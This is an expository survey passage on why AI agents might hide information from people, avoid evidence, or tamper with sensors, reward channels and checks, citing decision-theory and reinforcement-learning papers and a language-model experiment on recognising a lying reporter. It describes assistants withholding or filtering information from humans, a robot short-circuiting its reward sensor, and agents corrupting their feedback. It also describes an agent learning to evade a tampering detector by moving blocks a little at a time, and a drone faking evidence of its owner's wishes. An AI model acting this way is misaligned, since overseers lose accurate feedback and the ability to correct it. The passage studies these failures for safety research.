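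If the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, it never needs to interfere. In one example, an assistant tries to install some software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log of the installation, the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the human does nothing. If the assistant switches logging on first, the human runs the experiment only after a success, and the average outcome is worth 0.5, so the best assistant reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human approval, which earlier work found can give a system an incentive to hide error messages.

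The result changes when the assistant has private information. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of a package, only some of which work with the other software on the machine. The assistant can see which versions work, but it can tell the human only by removing entries from the list. If four versions are available and one works, a human with the full list has a one-in-four chance of picking it. If the assistant removes the other three, the human is certain to pick it. Emmons and colleagues prove that in some games of this kind every optimal pair of strategies requires interference, even though the human also plays optimally and can take the list at face value.

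This filtering is consistent with the rule that free information never hurts, because a human who knows that the assistant removes exactly the versions that don't work can learn from the shortened list which ones do. Emmons and colleagues give a second definition of interference, which compares the assistant's whole policies rather than its single actions and lets the human draw inferences from the policy. Under this definition the filtering doesn't count, and they prove that every such game has an optimal pair of strategies without interference. The proof extends the imitation argument. If the assistant switches to a more informative policy, the human can add the noise back and do at least as well as before.

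The theorem is less reassuring for a human who doesn't know the policy. That person would install the right version but could end up with a false belief about which versions exist. A human who knows the policy can still assign correct probabilities, which is why Emmons and colleagues call this interference rather than deception. They also prove that the assistant doesn't need to interfere if it can send the human unlimited free messages. They doubt this settles the matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

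Another incentive arises when the human chooses short-sightedly. Suppose a human is choosing between two computers on a cluster, both with ordinary processors, and has only a weak preference between their brands. The assistant must later choose between an ordinary computer and one with graphics processors, without knowing which the human prefers. If it corrupts the human's information so that one of the two computers looks like a graphics machine, it can learn the preference from the human's choice. An optimal human could make this unnecessary by using the original choice as a code, for instance by picking the first computer to signal a preference for graphics processors, but Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible. This incentive also disappears if the human and the assistant can communicate freely in both directions.

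The assistant may also interfere because the human makes mistakes. Emmons and colleagues use a standard model in which a person chooses option $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,EU(a)}$, so that errors are more common when the options are close in value. In their example, a human must choose between two settings of a command. The wrong setting is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. A perfect chooser gets 4 on average from either text. With $\beta = 1$, a human who reads the summary compares 4 with 0 and gets

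$$4 \times \frac{e^4}{e^4+1} \approx 3.93$$

while a human who reads the manual faces a gap of 1 half the time and a gap of 7 half the time, and gets

$$\tfrac12\left(1 \times \frac{e}{e+1} + 7 \times \frac{e^7}{e^7+1}\right) \approx 3.86$$

The assistant therefore withholds the manual. The extra detail itself causes the errors, so neither a channel nor knowledge of the assistant's policy helps.

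Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game in which a human picks one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities. The human sees one quality of every product, while the assistant sees the other quality of some of them and can hide products from the human. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. Hiding products became more beneficial as the assistant gained private information. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five products, effectively making the choice for the human.

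These theorems depend on shared goals. Emmons and colleagues recall earlier work in game theory showing that public information can leave every player worse off when their interests compete. Suppose two farmers know that hail will destroy one of their harvests, with equal odds for each. A harvest brings in 100, and each farmer's utility is the square root of their income. Alone, each expects a utility of 5. If they agree to share the surviving harvest, each gets about 7.07. But if a public forecast names the doomed farm before they sign, the farmer whose harvest is safe will refuse, so before the forecast each farmer expects only 5 again. Both would gain by breaking the forecaster's instruments, even though the forecasts are accurate and free. They could get the same benefit by signing before the forecast comes out.

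### Readings that the agent would misuse

An agent may also want to hide a reading from its later self if it expects that self to draw the wrong conclusion. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2024) shows how easily this happens to an agent that doesn't follow Bayes' rule. In the main example, the agent can start a project that brings 20 if conditions are good and −30 if they are bad, or do nothing and get 0. Conditions are good with probability 0.5, and the project is worth starting only if that probability rises above 0.6.

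Suppose a favorable report should raise the agent's belief to 0.5625, where the agent should still do nothing. If it overreacts and raises its belief to 0.625, it starts the project and loses 1.875 on average each time it sees such a report, so it would do better with no reports at all.

An agent that underreacts never does worse with a signal than without one, since the most it can do is miss an opportunity. However, it can do worse with a finer signal than with a coarser one. Suppose an agent always moves its belief only half as far as it should, and compare two kinds of report:

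| Report | Correct belief | Agent's belief | Starts the project? | Contribution to average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, unfavorable (probability 1/3) | 0 | 0.25 | No | 0 |
| Coarse, favorable (2/3) | 0.75 | 0.625 | Yes | 5 |
| Fine, unfavorable (1/3) | 0 | 0.25 | No | 0 |
| Fine, mildly favorable (1/3) | 0.625 | 0.5625 | No, by mistake | 0 |
| Fine, strongly favorable (1/3) | 0.875 | 0.6875 | Yes | 4.58 |

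The coarse report is a garbling of the fine one, yet the agent gets 5 with it and 4.58 with the fine one. Whitmeyer proves that, among updating rules that distort the correct belief in the same way whatever signal produced it, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and a strictly better signal always helps in some decision. Whitmeyer also constructs a rule outside this class that has the same property.

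An overreacting agent that foresaw its mistake would switch the reports off. An underreacting one would have a reason to tamper with its sensor so that it merged the two favorable reports. But an agent that knew its bias this well might correct for it, or decide beforehand to start the project after either favorable report. Tampering is useful only to an agent that can foresee the error but can't prevent it. An agent that judged everything by its distorted beliefs might never notice the error.

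A similar problem arises when the agent doesn't know how reliable its signal is and is ambiguity-averse, meaning that it dislikes bets with unknown odds. In an example from *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025), an agent has to guess which of two urns is the true one, and a correct guess is worth 1. It can first see the color of a ball from the true urn. One urn contains 6 green balls, 3 blue ones and 1 of unknown color, and the other contains 2 green balls, 5 blue ones and 3 of unknown color. Guessing without looking is worth 0.5. Suppose the agent values a bet with completely unknown odds at 0.25, while an agent that didn't mind ambiguity would value it at 0.5. Seeing the ball then raises the value of guessing to about 0.6 for the ambiguity-averse agent.

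If ten balls whose color and urn are both unknown are added, some agents will refuse to look, as Eichberger and Pasichnichenko note, and their formulas can be used to work out which. Before the draw, the agent can't assign a third of its probability to either urn. After seeing a ball of either color, it can't assign about 60%, because the extra balls make it less clear what the color indicates about the urn. An agent that values a bet with unknown odds at only 0.1 gets about 0.37 from guessing blind and 0.33 from looking first. If the agent is neutral about not knowing how likely each color is, it refuses to look whenever it values such a bet at less than about 0.22. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko cite a 2023 experiment in which most of the ambiguity-averse people also put a negative value on information.

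Li and Zhou (2015), in *Blackwell's Informativeness Ranking with Uncertainty Averse Preferences*, reply by considering agents that know the sensor model but are unsure how probable the hidden states are. If such an agent can commit in advance to a response for every possible reading, it values a signal at least as highly as any garbling of it, however much it dislikes ambiguity. As in the imitation argument, this is because the better signal makes a larger set of plans available. Without commitment, the agent may refuse a reading because it foresees that the reading would change its preferences and lead it to abandon the plan it now thinks best. Li and Zhou also identify kinds of ambiguity aversion that don't produce such reversals, and agents with these kinds accept free information even without commitment.

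The agent need not be unsure of any probability for this to happen. Ahmed and Salow use a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A fair lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and four gambles pay the following amounts in millions of dollars:

| Gamble | Number 1 | Numbers 2–11 | Numbers 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

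Most people prefer A to B but D to C, because D is a sure million. No utility function can produce both preferences, since the two pairs differ only in what they pay on numbers 12 to 100, and that payment is the same within each pair. Suppose someone with these preferences can find out for free whether the number is above 11. If it is, the choice within each pair no longer matters. If it isn't, A is the same as C and B is the same as D, so the person can't still prefer both A and D. In at least one choice, looking will make them willing to take the gamble they now reject, so they would rather not look.

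A bookmaker could exploit this by charging a dollar to withhold the news, which some philosophers take as proof that the preferences are irrational. Others reply that no such bookmakers exist, or that each choice can be rational even if the sequence is not. Ahmed and Salow don't take sides, but propose a weaker principle than Good's, that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. For example, it might program a computer to place a different bet depending on the answer, without learning the answer. Since the program may also place the same bet in every case, having this option can't make the agent worse off.

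An agent that can fix its responses in this way has no reason to tamper with a sensor. If it can't, it will try not to look, and if it can't avoid looking, it may disable the sensor. It doesn't need the sensor to show anything in particular, because a blank reading protects its plan as well as a favorable one.

### Evidence that the agent cannot identify

Ahmed and Salow's other exception, adapted from an example by the philosopher Timothy Williamson, concerns an agent that, unlike the agent in the earlier cases, doesn't know what its reading is. It glances at an unmarked clock with a single hand that can point in 60 directions. If the hand is at 53, the agent can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and the same goes for every other position.

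The agent can buy a bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the hand is at an odd position, or a similar bet on an even position. Before looking, it considers odd and even equally likely, so it should buy neither. Suppose it looks when the hand is at 53 and can only narrow the position to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so it now assigns a probability of 2/3 to even, buys the bet on even, and loses 60 cents. If the hand is at an even position, it buys the bet on odd and also loses. The agent can foresee that if it looks, it will lose money wherever the hand is, so it should not look.

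The agent would avoid the loss if it could reason that only a hand at 53 leaves exactly 52, 53 and 54 open. But it would then have to know exactly what its evidence was, and so could read the clock precisely. One objection Ahmed and Salow consider is that people can always tell what their evidence is, so the description of the case must be wrong. They answer that this is not obvious, and that a principle as simple as looking before choosing shouldn't depend on it. Another objection is that the agent would favor the middle of the range. If it gave the true position a probability of 0.8 and its neighbors 0.1 each, it would buy the winning bet. The problem arises, with suitable prices for the bets, only if each neighbor gets more than 0.25.

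A variant comes closer to tampering. Suppose the agent sees the clock for slightly longer when the position is odd, which lets it identify the position exactly, but it can't tell that its look was longer. Its belief that the position is odd then rises from 0.5 to 1 if the position is odd, and to 2/3 if it is even. The agent can therefore expect to become more confident of an odd position in both cases, which the first step of the proof shows is impossible for an agent that knows its sensor. An agent rewarded for this belief would want to look, but an agent that values money would still refuse to look, because it would then buy the bet on odd in both cases and lose 10 cents on average.

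In *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*, Salow argues that nobody can deliberately bias an inquiry like this. Someone who wants to believe they are popular cannot set up an investigation that they expect to favor that conclusion whether or not it is true. Salow takes this as support for the principle that agents can always tell what their evidence is, a principle that would also rule out the clock cases. If a sensor stores a definite number and the agent can read it back, the agent can tell what its evidence is. When the agent can't tell, it has a reason to look away from the clock or paint marks on it, but no reason to move the hand.

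### When the act of tampering is itself evidence

The remaining exceptions depend on a dispute about what expected utility is. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good it would be to learn that the agent had done it, while causal decision theory rates an act only by what it causes. Newcomb's problem is the standard case where they disagree. The agent can take only an opaque box, or can also take a transparent box that contains $1,000. The opaque box contains $1 million if a reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, since doing so is good evidence that the million is there. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, since the choice can't change what the boxes contain.

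Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the experimenters will reveal the contents of the opaque box before the choice, unless the agent pays them $1. An agent that knows what is in the box will take both boxes, because its choice is no longer evidence about the contents. The predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent expects to see an empty box. If it pays to stay ignorant, it will take only the opaque box, and it expects to find a million dollars there. It therefore pays, but only to stop its later self from taking both boxes. It wouldn't need to pay if it could commit to taking only the opaque box.

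An agent that follows causal decision theory can also refuse free evidence, as Maher (1990) shows in *Symptomatic acts and the value of evidence in causal decision theory*. A symptomatic act is evidence for a state that it does nothing to cause. Suppose a psychologist, whose predictions are right 80% of the time, has predicted whether the agent will look into a certain box. The psychologist has laid a coin heads up if they predicted that the agent would look, and tails up otherwise. After looking or not looking, the agent may bet on heads, winning 1 if it is right and losing 2 if it is wrong. It now gives heads a probability of 0.5, so the bet is worth −0.5 to it. If it looks, it will then treat its own looking as evidence, raise the probability to 0.8 and take the bet. By its present estimate, taking the bet would be a mistake, so it prefers not to look.

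Maher proves that under causal decision theory, an agent that can control its future choices is always permitted to make a free observation. Skyrms had found that gathering free evidence is also rational under the theory whenever looking is not itself evidence about the payoffs. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz adds that looking is always permitted in cases like this one under a stricter version of the theory, which rules out any act that would seem worse than an alternative once the agent had chosen it.

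In all these cases the agent only avoids a reading. In Isaacs and Levinstein's main example, the agent corrupts its sensor, and no later decision depends on the result. Kidnappers toss a fair coin and will free their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light indicates the result with 90% accuracy, green for heads and red for tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light to show red in any later round. After each round, the kidnappers erase his memory of it, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

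If John's policy is not to pay, a red light means that he will be tortured with probability 0.9. If his policy is to pay, the red light he sees may be the result of his own earlier rigging, which makes it weaker evidence. In a version where the light is bright in one round and dim in the other, in random order, he sees a dim red light with probability 0.945 if the coin landed tails and 0.145 if it landed heads. His probability of torture after seeing one is then

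$$\frac{0.945}{0.945 + 0.145} \approx 0.867$$

Paying is therefore better news than not paying, and under evidential decision theory, John should pay. But the coin has already landed, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't.

John's utility depends on what happens to him, not on the color of the light. He knows how the rigging works, and it has no effect on the outcome. The proof fails for him because it assumes that the hidden state has the same probability whether or not the agent tampers, while evidential decision theory allows the act of tampering to change that probability. The tampering is also unusual because it makes the light show bad news more often, so that each red light is less alarming.

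Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that evidential decision theory is mistaken. Under causal decision theory, John should keep his dollar. The same is true under functional decision theory, a rival that evaluates choices by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure gave a different answer, and that recommends taking only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein note that the case also works with twins who are sure to choose alike, which answers an objection that defenders of evidential decision theory might raise about the memory loss. On a minority view about how people should reason when they don't know what time it is, the incentive to pay disappears in the original version but remains in the version with bright and dim lights. Isaacs and Levinstein also suggest that John might not pay if evidential decision theory required him to choose only acts that still looked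 best once he had decided on them, but they doubt that it should, because the requirement sometimes rules out every option.

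## Whether an agent can learn how reliable its sensor is

Most of the agents discussed so far knew from the start how their sensors work. An agent that has to learn this may have only the sensor's own readings as evidence, and these may never be enough to show how reliable the sensor is.

Suppose an agent keeps choosing between two buttons, exactly one of which pays a point each round. It never sees the points and depends on a reporter to tell it what each press earned. For four rounds the left button pays, according to the reports. Then the reports reverse, and the right button appears to pay. Perhaps the payouts have swapped and the reporter is honest, or perhaps the payouts are unchanged and the reporter now reports the opposite of every result. Both explanations predict the same report after every press, however long the game goes on. Bayes' rule therefore leaves their relative probability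 where it started:

$$\frac{P(\text{swap} \mid \text{reports})}{P(\text{liar} \mid \text{reports})} = \frac{P(\text{swap})}{P(\text{liar})} \times \frac{P(\text{reports} \mid \text{swap})}{P(\text{reports} \mid \text{liar})}$$

The last fraction is always 1, so an agent that initially considers a swap three times as probable as a lying reporter will hold the same opinion after a million rounds. Hibbard's agent learned from experience what its switch did to its sensors, but a built-in preference for short programs helped it. That preference helps little here, because a swap of the payouts and a reversal of the reports take about equally long to describe.

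### Corrupt rewards and the no-free-lunch theorem

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, turn this difficulty into a general theorem. In their corrupt-reward decision process, an agent moves between states and always knows which state it is in. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only

$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

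where $C_s$ is the corruption function for that state. In an honest state it leaves the reward as it is, while in a corrupt state it can turn the reward into anything. One of their examples is a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that the sensor reads 1 whatever the true reward is. They measure an agent by its regret, the amount of true reward it misses compared with the best policy for someone who knows the true rewards.

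The theorem is that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent's worst-case regret is less than half that of the worst agent imaginable. The proof gives every world a mirror image:

$$\dot R^-(s) = 1 - \dot R(s), \qquad C^-_s(x) = C_s(1-x)$$

In the mirror world, good states become bad and bad states good, but the new corruption function cancels the change, so the agent sees the same rewards and behaves the same way in both worlds. If it collects a true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original world, it collects $t - G$ in the mirror world. Let $M$ and $m$ be the most and the least true reward that any policy could collect in the original. The agent's regret is then $M - G$ in the original and $(t-m)-(t-G) = G - m$ in the mirror. These add up to $M - m$ whatever the agent does, so one of them is at least half of $M - m$. Applying this to the world with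 the largest possible gap between $M$ and $m$ gives the theorem.

The robot might suspect that the reward for the shower is corrupt and bake cakes instead, but for all it knows, the reward for cakes is the corrupt one. The theorem concerns the worst possible world. An agent with a well-founded prior belief about its sensor can do much better on average, but it can't get that belief from the rewards it observes.

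Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by allowing only a few corrupt states, letting the agent reach any state and stay there, and making high true rewards common. They also consider an agent that tries to maximize the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence about it, which makes its utility outcome-based. Even this agent can lose $1 - 1/n$ per step in the long run, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The agent explores every state and settles in the one that seems best given its evidence. But in another possible world with the same readings, that state has the lowest true reward and some state with a very low reading has the highest.

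This doesn't contradict the proof about tampering, which compares what the agent expects under its own sensor model. The agent here also does as well as it can given its beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong, and nothing it sees will correct them. Everitt and colleagues note that their negative results don't apply when the exact relation between observed and true reward is known.

### Evidence from outside the channel

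An ordinary reinforcement learner can observe a state's reward only while in that state. If the shower corrupts the robot's sensor, every reading the robot gets about the shower comes from a corrupt sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about one state while it is in another. For instance, while the robot is in the kitchen, it could ask a person there whether standing in the shower is useful.

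Suppose at most $q$ states corrupt the information an agent receives there. The agent can then learn the true reward of any state it can observe either from a state its designers have made safe or from more than $2q$ different states. With more than $2q$, at most $q$ observations are wrong, so most of them give the true value. If there is one corrupt state, observations from three states are always enough, and two are enough if they agree, because both states would have to be corrupt to give the same false value.

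Everitt and colleagues prove that under these conditions an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite expected time. Their proof uses an agent that moves at random, so the bound on that time is very large. For ten states, four actions and an average journey of at most five steps between any two states, the bound is about 21 billion steps.

They expect stories and careful human evaluations to meet the conditions in practice, because either can describe the shower to a robot that is somewhere else. Watching a person act is a borderline case, since it mostly tells the agent about states close to the present one. A person who is wrong about showers would mislead the robot wherever it was, so all this assumes that the corruption depends on where the agent is and not on which state the information is about.

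An agent without outside information can still limit the damage by choosing at random among the states with high readings, which Everitt and colleagues call quantilisation. They tested this on a small grid with four good tiles and one corrupt tile that looked slightly better. A standard learner went to the corrupt tile and got an average true reward of 0.01. A quantilising agent never found out which tile was corrupt but averaged 0.77, with large differences between runs. Its average was only 0.05 when the grid had a single good tile.

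Later work has replaced independent data with other assumptions. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, assume that true reward changes gradually between neighboring states, so a corrupt state stands out. In their test grid, two corners show a reward of 11 although their neighbors show 6 or 7. Their algorithm marks such states as corrupt and replaces their rewards with a cautious estimate from the uncorrupted states. A learner using the algorithm reached the best possible total of 64, while one that trusted the readings got 48. The learner using the algorithm needed about twice as many episodes as one that saw the true rewards. The method would wrongly reject a state whose true reward was much higher than its neighbors', and it would miss corruption that rose gradually from state to state.

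Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, study how many checks an agent needs. Their agent chooses repeatedly between several options while an attacker alters the rewards it sees. The attacker can report 0 for every option except a bad one. The agent soon gives up on the others, so the attacker has few rewards left to fake. The number it must fake grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it roughly doubles between a thousand rounds and a million. Rangi and colleagues prove that an agent can recover by obtaining verified rewards, that the expected number it needs also grows logarithmically, and that fewer are not enough. If checks have a fixed cap that becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds as the game gets longer, full recovery is impossible against an attacker who can fake without limit.

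The problem is easier if the sensor sometimes shows no reward but never shows a false one. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose monitor either shows the true reward or shows nothing. If the agent can never see the reward for some action, it can't tell whether the action leads to a treasure chest or a snake. The paper's algorithm tries such actions often enough to establish that the reward stays hidden, then assumes the reward is the lowest possible. Rewards count in this framework even when the agent doesn't see them. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can switch its monitor on but is penalized for doing so. The best policy is to leave the monitor off and walk to the goal, where the agent collects a reward it never observes.

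### Can language models use a verified record?

These theorems show when the evidence is sufficient, but an agent still has to draw the right conclusion from it. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) gives language models the two-button problem and one piece of evidence that settles it. The instructions state that the reports were accurate through round 4. After that, the payouts may have swapped, the reporter may have permanently switched to reporting the opposite of every result, or both, or neither.

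The model then receives a log of eight rounds and a "verified record" of one of them. The record might show that the press in round 5 actually earned 0 points and that the reporter had also reported 0. This match means the reporter is honest, whereas a mismatch would mean it was lying. One record is enough because a dishonest reporter gives a false report every time.

The four possible situations form two pairs with identical logs, and only the record separates the members of a pair. A model that ignored the record and called the reporter a liar whenever the reports reversed would therefore be right exactly half the time. Nik Khah built 64 games, wrote each in four styles, and presented each history in five versions:

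- with the record;
- without it;
- with the answer stated outright;
- with both the answer and the record;
- with the record and a reminder that payouts swap about as often as reporters start lying.

With two questions about each history, each model received 10,240 prompts. The models had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning.

The models came from two families released in 2024, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, was right only 62% of the time even with the answer in front of it, so Nik Khah set its other results aside. The other three judged the reporter correctly this often when they had the record:

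| Model | Honest, payouts unchanged | Honest, payouts swapped | Lying, payouts unchanged | Lying, payouts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 84.4% | 75.8% | 93.4% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 61.7% | 41.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 70B | 74.2% | 52.3% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The two largest models caught a lying reporter at least 99.6% of the time. But when nothing had changed, Qwen 72B called an honest reporter a liar in 38% of cases and Llama 70B in 26%. These false accusations rose to 58% and 48% when the payouts had swapped. Nik Khah had predicted 35% for Qwen 72B in the swapped games before running the full test.

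When the answer was stated outright, Qwen 72B was right every time and Llama 70B was right 96% of the time, so misunderstanding the question does not explain their errors in the unchanged games. The models also use the record. Without the record, Qwen 72B answered that the reporter was lying every time the reports had reversed, and 19% of the time when they had not. With the record, its answers matched the simple reversal rule only 55% of the time.

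Verdicts on honest reporters depended heavily on details that carry no information about the reporter. In unchanged games, Qwen 72B was 35 percentage points less accurate when the record covered round 6 instead of round 5. The letter that stood for "honest" mattered more for Llama 70B, making a difference of 21 to 32 points. These two details always varied together in the original games, so Nik Khah made a second set to separate them. Neither detail changed the verdicts on lying reporters by more than 3.5 points. The reminder about swaps didn't help. When Llama 70B was told outright that nothing had changed, adding a correct record that confirmed this lowered its accuracy from 96% to 71%.

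The other question asked which of two new buttons wins, with the reporter as the only source of information. If the reporter lies, the right choice is the button it reports as losing. In games where the Qwen models had correctly identified a liar, more than 80% of their choices were still the button it reported as winning. For Llama 70B, the figure was about 60%. The models answered the two questions in separate prompts, so they would have had to work out again that the reporter was lying before using that to choose a button.

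Nik Khah also set two checks in advance. A model should score at least 90% when the answer is stated, and it should not do better with the record alone than with the record and the answer together. All three larger models pass on their overall scores, but four results fail if the checks apply to each situation separately. Both large models score below 90% on honest reporters with swapped payouts, even with the answer stated. Llama 70B also does better without the answer than with it on honest reporters in unchanged games and, by a single prompt out of 256, on lying reporters in swapped games. Applying the checks this way rules out the 26%, 58% and 48% results but not the 38% result.

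The single-letter format is another limit. A model that can write out its reasoning can easily compare two numbers, and Nik Khah accepts that such a model might recognize honest reporters more often. The models are also two years old. The experiment therefore supports only the narrow conclusion that a model can have conclusive evidence about a reporter in its prompt and still misjudge the reporter in one direction much more than the other.

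### What each mistake costs

Suppose the reporter is honest with probability 0.9, and an agent has to choose between two new buttons after hearing which one pays. Following the report earns 0.9 points on average. With a perfect check the agent would earn 1, because it could reverse a liar's reports. If it instead acted on verdicts as accurate as Qwen 72B's in the unchanged games, it would earn

$$0.9 \times 0.62 + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.66$$

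which is less than it would earn with no check. Acting on such verdicts is worthwhile only if reporters lie more than about 28% of the time. An agent that knew its own error rates would avoid the loss. After a verdict of "lying" it would put the probability of a lie at only about 0.23, and it would go on following the report.

An agent that distrusts a sensor can also ignore it instead of reversing its readings. The agent then loses the sensor's whole value of information, which was 0.134 per crate for the warehouse robot's camera, and no longer has a reason to protect the sensor from damage. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (2026) describes language models that received correct sensor data but gave answers that agreed with users who contradicted it. Numerical readings had almost no influence on the answers. The models' neglect of the data depended on its numerical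 format, so reasonable caution about faulty sensors doesn't explain it.

An agent that trusts a broken sensor can mistake tampering for good work. Suppose the house robot knows that baking cakes has a true reward of 0.6, and that its sensor will read 1 in the shower. It believes with probability $t$ that this reading is correct, and that otherwise the shower's true reward is 0. The shower's expected reward is therefore $t$, so the robot goes there if $t$ is above 0.6. The sensor would read 1 in either case, so standing in the shower never changes $t$. The robot values real outcomes and updates its beliefs correctly, but it may still spend all its time short-circuiting its sensor for no true reward.

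### When the agent can reach the checks

An independent check that agrees with a report can make it much less likely that the report is a lie. Suppose a reporter lies with probability 0.1, and a check on the same result is false with probability 0.05, whether or not the reporter lies. If the two agree, either both are right, which has probability 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, or both are wrong, which has probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. Agreement therefore lowers the probability of a lie from 10% to about 0.6%. But if the same cause corrupts both, so that the check is false exactly when the reporter lies, the two always agree and the probability stays at 10%. An agent that can tamper with both may be that cause.

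A check also covers only what it examines. Nik Khah's single record is enough because the rule says that liars never stop lying. If a reporter lied at random in one round out of ten, it would take 44 checks of randomly chosen rounds to bring the chance of catching no lies below 1%. If the reporter could tell which rounds would be checked, it could tell the truth in those rounds and pass every time.

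Most of the positive results assume that the agent can't interfere with the checks. Rangi and colleagues assume that nobody can alter a verified reward, and Kazemipour and colleagues assume that the monitor never reports anything false. The majority vote of Everitt and colleagues works only if the number of corrupt states is limited. If two of five observers are corrupt, the other three can outvote them, but an agent that can corrupt a third can decide the vote. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent's actions can change the corruption, or when the signal indicating the agent's state can be corrupt.

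Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, study agents that can tamper with all their feedback. The agents collect apples in a simulated room, where the distance between two movable blocks encodes the feedback. A standard learner moved the blocks in 78% of episodes and collected almost no apples. In decoupled approval, the agent picks two actions independently at each step, carries out one and asks a supervisor to approve the other. If tampering adds the same amount to any feedback, it favors no action over another on average, so training doesn't reinforce tampering. The better of two such agents tampered in 6% of episodes, the same rate as an agent whose feedback could not be corrupted. The agent still doesn't learn from this method whether its feedback is corrupt, and the guarantee fails if an action can raise the approval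 for itself specifically. The method also needs an accurate supervisor, and the experiment used a simulated one.

Uesato and colleagues also trained a neural network to detect tampering. It caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. They then trained a new agent, penalizing it whenever the detector flagged possible tampering. This agent eventually learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off in 46% of episodes. A detector's accuracy on old cases is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform once an agent has trained against it.

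Human supervision has a similar weakness. Everitt and Hutter point out in their 2018 report that once an agent controls the channel that carries a person's judgments, that person no longer effectively supervises it. They suggest withholding high reward for a situation that looks good until data from other, trusted situations confirms that it is good. But they expect that a long enough series of corrupt data could mislead many practical systems that learn what to reward. Encrypting or isolating the reward process may help for a time, but Everitt and Hutter doubt in their later paper that this will keep working against increasingly capable agents.

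Checks are therefore most informative when people make them before an agent can interfere, or by a route that its actions don't affect. By the imitation argument, an agent that values outcomes and has an accurate model of a check gains nothing by spoiling it, even if it can. But an agent whose goal is the signal itself may have a strong reason to fake the check along with the sensor.

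## Whether an agent's goal is the outcome or the reading

The proof about tampering assumes that the agent's utility function is about the world. Designers can't simply write such a function into a system that learns its own concepts. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes expects the world model of a capable agent to be "a big mess of unlabeled items referencing each other". One item may stand for intact crates, but nobody has labeled it. Hibbard assumed that an algorithm could find the right item from a description. Without such an algorithm, designers have to give the agent a reading to maximize, or examples from which to infer what they want.

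Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot show it a thousand camera pictures, labelled "good" if the crate is intact and "bad" if it isn't. The goals "the crate is intact" and "the picture shows an intact crate" both fit all thousand labels. The designers could add some pictures of taped-up photographs and label them "bad". That would rule out the simplest version of the second goal, but "the picture shows an intact crate and no visible tape" would still fit. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares treats learning from labelled data as an open problem for this kind of reason, and warns that a machine will act as programmed even where the program is a poor match for its designers' intentions.

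*Agents over Cartesian world models* sorts utility functions by whether they score actions, readings, states of the environment or the agent's internal states. The labels don't show which of these the robot has learned to score.

### Agents that are unsure what to value

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) starts from the complaint that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is reward, which is not what people want from them. Write $h$ for a complete history of actions and readings up to some final step $m$. A reward maximizer values an action at

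$$V(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a)\,(r_1 + \dots + r_m)$$

Dewey's alternative, the value learner, has a set of candidate utility functions and a rule for how each history bears on which of them is right. It values an action at

$$V(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

The designers don't need to know the right utility function, but they must supply the rule $P(U \mid h)$, which determines what counts as evidence about it.

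*Value learners and wireheading* illustrates the idea with a drone that can deliver a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. Suppose the drone assigns probability 0.6 to the owner wanting it at work. Delivering to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0, so flying straight to work is worth 0.6. If the drone can ask first, and the delay reduces the value by 0.1, asking is worth 0.9. So far, the example only shows the value of information again.

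But suppose the drone can also write itself the message "home", and its rule treats every message as genuine. After that message, the rule gives probability 1 to the utility function that favors home. The drone is close to the house, so it delivers there at once and counts the result as worth 1, more than it expects from asking. It has faked evidence for a goal that is easy to satisfy, without any reward signal being involved. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when agents that learn their values have this problem and describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids it.

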